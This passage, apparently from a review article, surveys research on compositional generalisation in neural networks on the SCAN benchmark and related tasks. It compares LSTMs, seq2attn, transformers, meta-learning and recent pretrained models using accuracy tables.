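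Adding composed "jump" commands to the training data improved accuracy only gradually. With 8 of them, the best network for this split got 38.3% of the remaining composed "jump" commands right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had the rule for "twice" and treated "jump" as a verb would not need 32 examples.

The success on "turn left" was also oddly uneven. In the LSTM's median run, all 45 errors were on two-part commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". For example, the network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

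Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a small English-French translation experiment. They added the sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation 1,000 times to the training data of an LSTM with attention. They then tested the network on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

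### New combinations of familiar words

The failure on "jump" may reflect difficulty learning a new word more than difficulty composing. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) made this point in *Rearranging the Familiar* and designed tests in which every word is familiar. They used the same LSTM and withheld particular phrases containing "right". In the table, "verb" stands for any of the four verbs.

| Withheld phrase | Related training examples | Accuracy |
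|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% |
| verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5% |
| verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6% |
| verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5% |

The network could put a new verb into a phrase it had practised with other verbs, but it could not reliably build "around right" from separate experience with "around" and "right". The second row also shows that length is not the only problem, because "jump right" is shorter than the phrases the network had learned.

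When "look" was the only verb paired with "around right" in training, the LSTM was almost perfect on "jump around right". This training included all of the roughly 1,100 commands with "look around right", but 64 of them were enough for roughly 70% accuracy, and performance peaked at 512. Loula and colleagues take the slow rise in accuracy with more examples as a sign that the network gradually learns a specific phrase instead of the general rule.

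"Around right" is also hard because, when it is missing from training, "around" is always followed by "left", so the data fit two rules equally well. "Around" could mean "do this at each of four turns in the direction named next" or "do this at each of four left turns". A person would choose the first because "left" and "right" behave alike everywhere else, but the training loss does not favour it. The training data for the two paths in CTL++ were similarly ambiguous.

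### Seq2attn on SCAN

The errors of seq2attn, which had passed every lookup test, show this ambiguity. Korrel and colleagues trained ten seq2attn models and ten baseline models, which were Lake and Baroni's LSTM with attention added. They tested all of them on commands containing "jump around right".

| Verbs seen with "around right" in training | LSTM with attention | Seq2attn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26% | 36.23% |
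| "Look" only | 95.19% | 94.32% |

Seq2attn did far better than the baseline when it had to build the phrase from its parts, but it scored far below the 100% it reached on lookup tables. Its attention patterns explain most of the errors. The model attends to one input word for each action, and it turned right when it attended to "right" but left when it attended to "around". In training, "around" always appeared with "left", so the decoder could use either word as the signal to turn left.

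This could hardly happen in the lookup task, because tables t1 to t6 each appear in chains with several others, so no table name can stand in for another. Each input symbol also accounts for exactly one output string, while "around" has no action of its own and changes how often other words' actions occur. The perfect lookup scores therefore depended partly on data that made each symbol's effect easy to isolate. Korrel and colleagues caution that the task's simplicity limits what it can show about harder domains.

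Seq2attn needed little evidence against the wrong rule. Its accuracy levelled off after only 16 examples of "look around right", and more examples added just over five percentage points. The baseline gained about 50 points between 16 and 512 examples. The restricted decoder did not reliably lead the model to the right rule, but it helped the model learn that rule much faster once the data supported it.

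### Adding more verbs

Patel and colleagues argue that experiments on the "jump" split had underestimated ordinary networks. In that split, a network has only three verbs from which to learn how verbs combine with other words. The researchers added new verbs such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action and the same grammar as the existing verbs. They removed old examples so that the training set was no larger than before. "Jump" still appeared only by itself in training, and the test set stayed the same.

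Accuracy rose with the number of verbs for both standard sequence-to-sequence LSTMs and transformers. Patel and colleagues describe the results with enough verbs as near-perfect. The vector for "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which had not happened in Lake and Baroni's LSTM.

The new verbs had to appear in a range of commands. Patel and colleagues also tried a skewed training set in which 10% of the verbs had 500 composed examples each, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. Both kinds of model struggled, so a long list of verbs does not help if most of them have hardly any examples. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* cites a 2025 study that likewise ties systematic generalisation to how a data set distributes its components.

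Patel and colleagues ran a further experiment, with a transformer only, that helps to separate learning the rules from learning the word. They first trained the model on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. It did very badly on "jump" if all the weights could change in the second stage, but was almost perfect if only the word vectors and the output layer could change. The rules it had learned from 50 verbs also worked for "jump", as long as training on the original data did not overwrite them. That training did not favour preserving the rules, because the model could fit the smaller data set without them.

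This is a good answer to the claim that ordinary recurrent networks cannot use a word they have learned in isolation, but a weaker one to the complaint that they need too much data. Lake and Baroni later gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language with four colour words and three function words. The participants then answered new instructions exactly right 80.7% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the networks, since the participants already knew a language and the networks started from random weights.

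With few verbs, the scores of both the LSTMs and the transformers also varied widely with the random seed, but the variation shrank as the number of verbs grew. Richer data made success on SCAN more dependable, whereas in the lookup search by Liška and colleagues, success was rare and due to chance in training.

### Practising with changing meanings

In 2023, Lake and Baroni applied the changing word meanings of Lake's 2019 study to SCAN, but with a standard transformer instead of a recurrent network. Each episode had ten solved commands and a new one to answer. In most episodes, they randomly swapped the meanings of six words: the four verbs, "left" and "right". "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next, so the model had to work out the current meanings from the solved examples. "Twice", "around" and the other function words kept their meanings.

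| Split | Same architecture, ordinary training | With changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| "Around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| "Opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |

The training helped the model a lot. The experimenters chose which words could swap meanings, and this indicated that those words could fill similar places in a command. The swaps also put "jump" into composed commands during training, though with other meanings. By the time of the test, the model had been trained on "jump twice" many times and only had to get the meaning of "jump" from a solved example. This is much easier than what the original split required of Lake and Baroni's LSTM.

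Swapping words did not help with length, and the model got every test command in the length split wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the particular question is new, but does not extend to kinds of generalisation the model has not practised.

Later tests of their coloured-disc model support this. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it one instruction with every possible assignment of words to colours. In the solved examples, one colour appeared only by itself. Which colour this was should not matter, but the model was right 62% of the time when it was green and 16% when it was yellow. Showing the solved examples in random order raised both scores, but yellow still reached only 41%. They also retrained the model without any rules whose output was four items long. It could not reliably learn such rules afterwards, although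 its training had included shorter and longer ones. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also concludes that the model does not compose reliably.

This kind of training, called meta-learning, can also help recurrent networks. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) used a version of it to train an LSTM on SCAN splits where the test combines familiar words in ways as different as possible from those in training. The LSTM improved about as much as it did with a method that creates extra training examples by recombining existing ones.

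### Results from 2025 and 2026

Larger, pretrained models still have this difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two pretrained transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on SCAN. Both date from 2024 and are small by current standards, but they are thousands of times larger than Lake and Baroni's networks.

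| Model and training | Length | "Turn left" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary training | 11.88% | 69.03% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 18.49% | 71.52% |
| Qwen, ordinary training | 18.41% | 78.06% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 22.68% | 79.13% |

In the reinforcement-learning runs shown here, the model received a reward only if its whole answer was correct. Its scores on the length split are close to those of the best recurrent networks from 2017, and its scores on "turn left" are lower than the LSTM's 90.0%. The training methods differ too much for a direct comparison of architectures, but the similar length scores suggest that recurrence alone does not explain the recurrent networks' low scores on that split.

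Reinforcement learning seems to have made Llama's correct answers more likely rather than teaching it to handle new commands. When Fu and Liu gave Llama ten tries at each command in the length split, it answered about 24% of the commands correctly at least once with either kind of training.

*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that heavily modified networks and systems that combine networks with symbolic programs have reached perfect or near-perfect scores on SCAN and similar benchmarks. According to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), MIRAGE, a purpose-built system with two interacting processes, scored 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars instead. However, MIRAGE receives a specification of the grammar, so its score shows that a system can apply a grammar it has been given, while the recurrent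 networks had to find the grammar in the examples.

The most recent scores for plain recurrent networks come from other tasks. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained LSTMs on 21 tasks that a finite-state automaton can solve, with sequences of up to 40 symbols. On sequences of 41 to 500 symbols, the LSTMs averaged 100% on 15 of the 21. They did much worse on ListOps, which applies nested operations to lists of digits, such as finding the largest item in a list when one item is the result of another operation. After training on expressions up to three levels deep, the LSTM averaged 65.9% at that depth and 44.9% on expressions up to five levels deep. The best ordinary transformer scored 68.2% and 39.0%.

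### Which lookup-table findings carry over

Results on SCAN support the finding that ordinary networks have most trouble with a part they were trained on only in isolation. The unguided lookup networks did worst on chains with tables they had learned only as atomic tasks, and the LSTM did worst on commands that combined "jump" with other words, although both handled these parts correctly by themselves. SCAN results also support the suspicion that the early lookup networks failed partly because their training data were too limited, since Patel and colleagues improved the same kinds of network by changing only the data.

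The plain LSTM's perfect score on chains of ten tables is harder to extend to language because that network only had to track the current string. Pert and colleagues' results suggest that LSTMs can often do this for hundreds of steps, but a SCAN command requires more. In "walk thrice after jump left", the network has to remember "walk thrice" while it reads the phrase it must carry out first, and nested expressions can require it to remember several unfinished operations at once.

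It is also uncertain whether the remedy for "jump" would work for lookup tables. The verbs in SCAN are interchangeable apart from the action each one names, so a network can handle a new verb by giving it a vector close to those of the others. A new lookup table has the same role as the old ones, but its eight entries are arbitrary, and the network must retrieve the right one in the middle of a chain. Training on more tables might teach the network a general way to do this or only give it more to memorise. Repeating the held-out-tables test of Hupkes and colleagues with 50 or 100 tables in the training chains, instead of six, could settle this.
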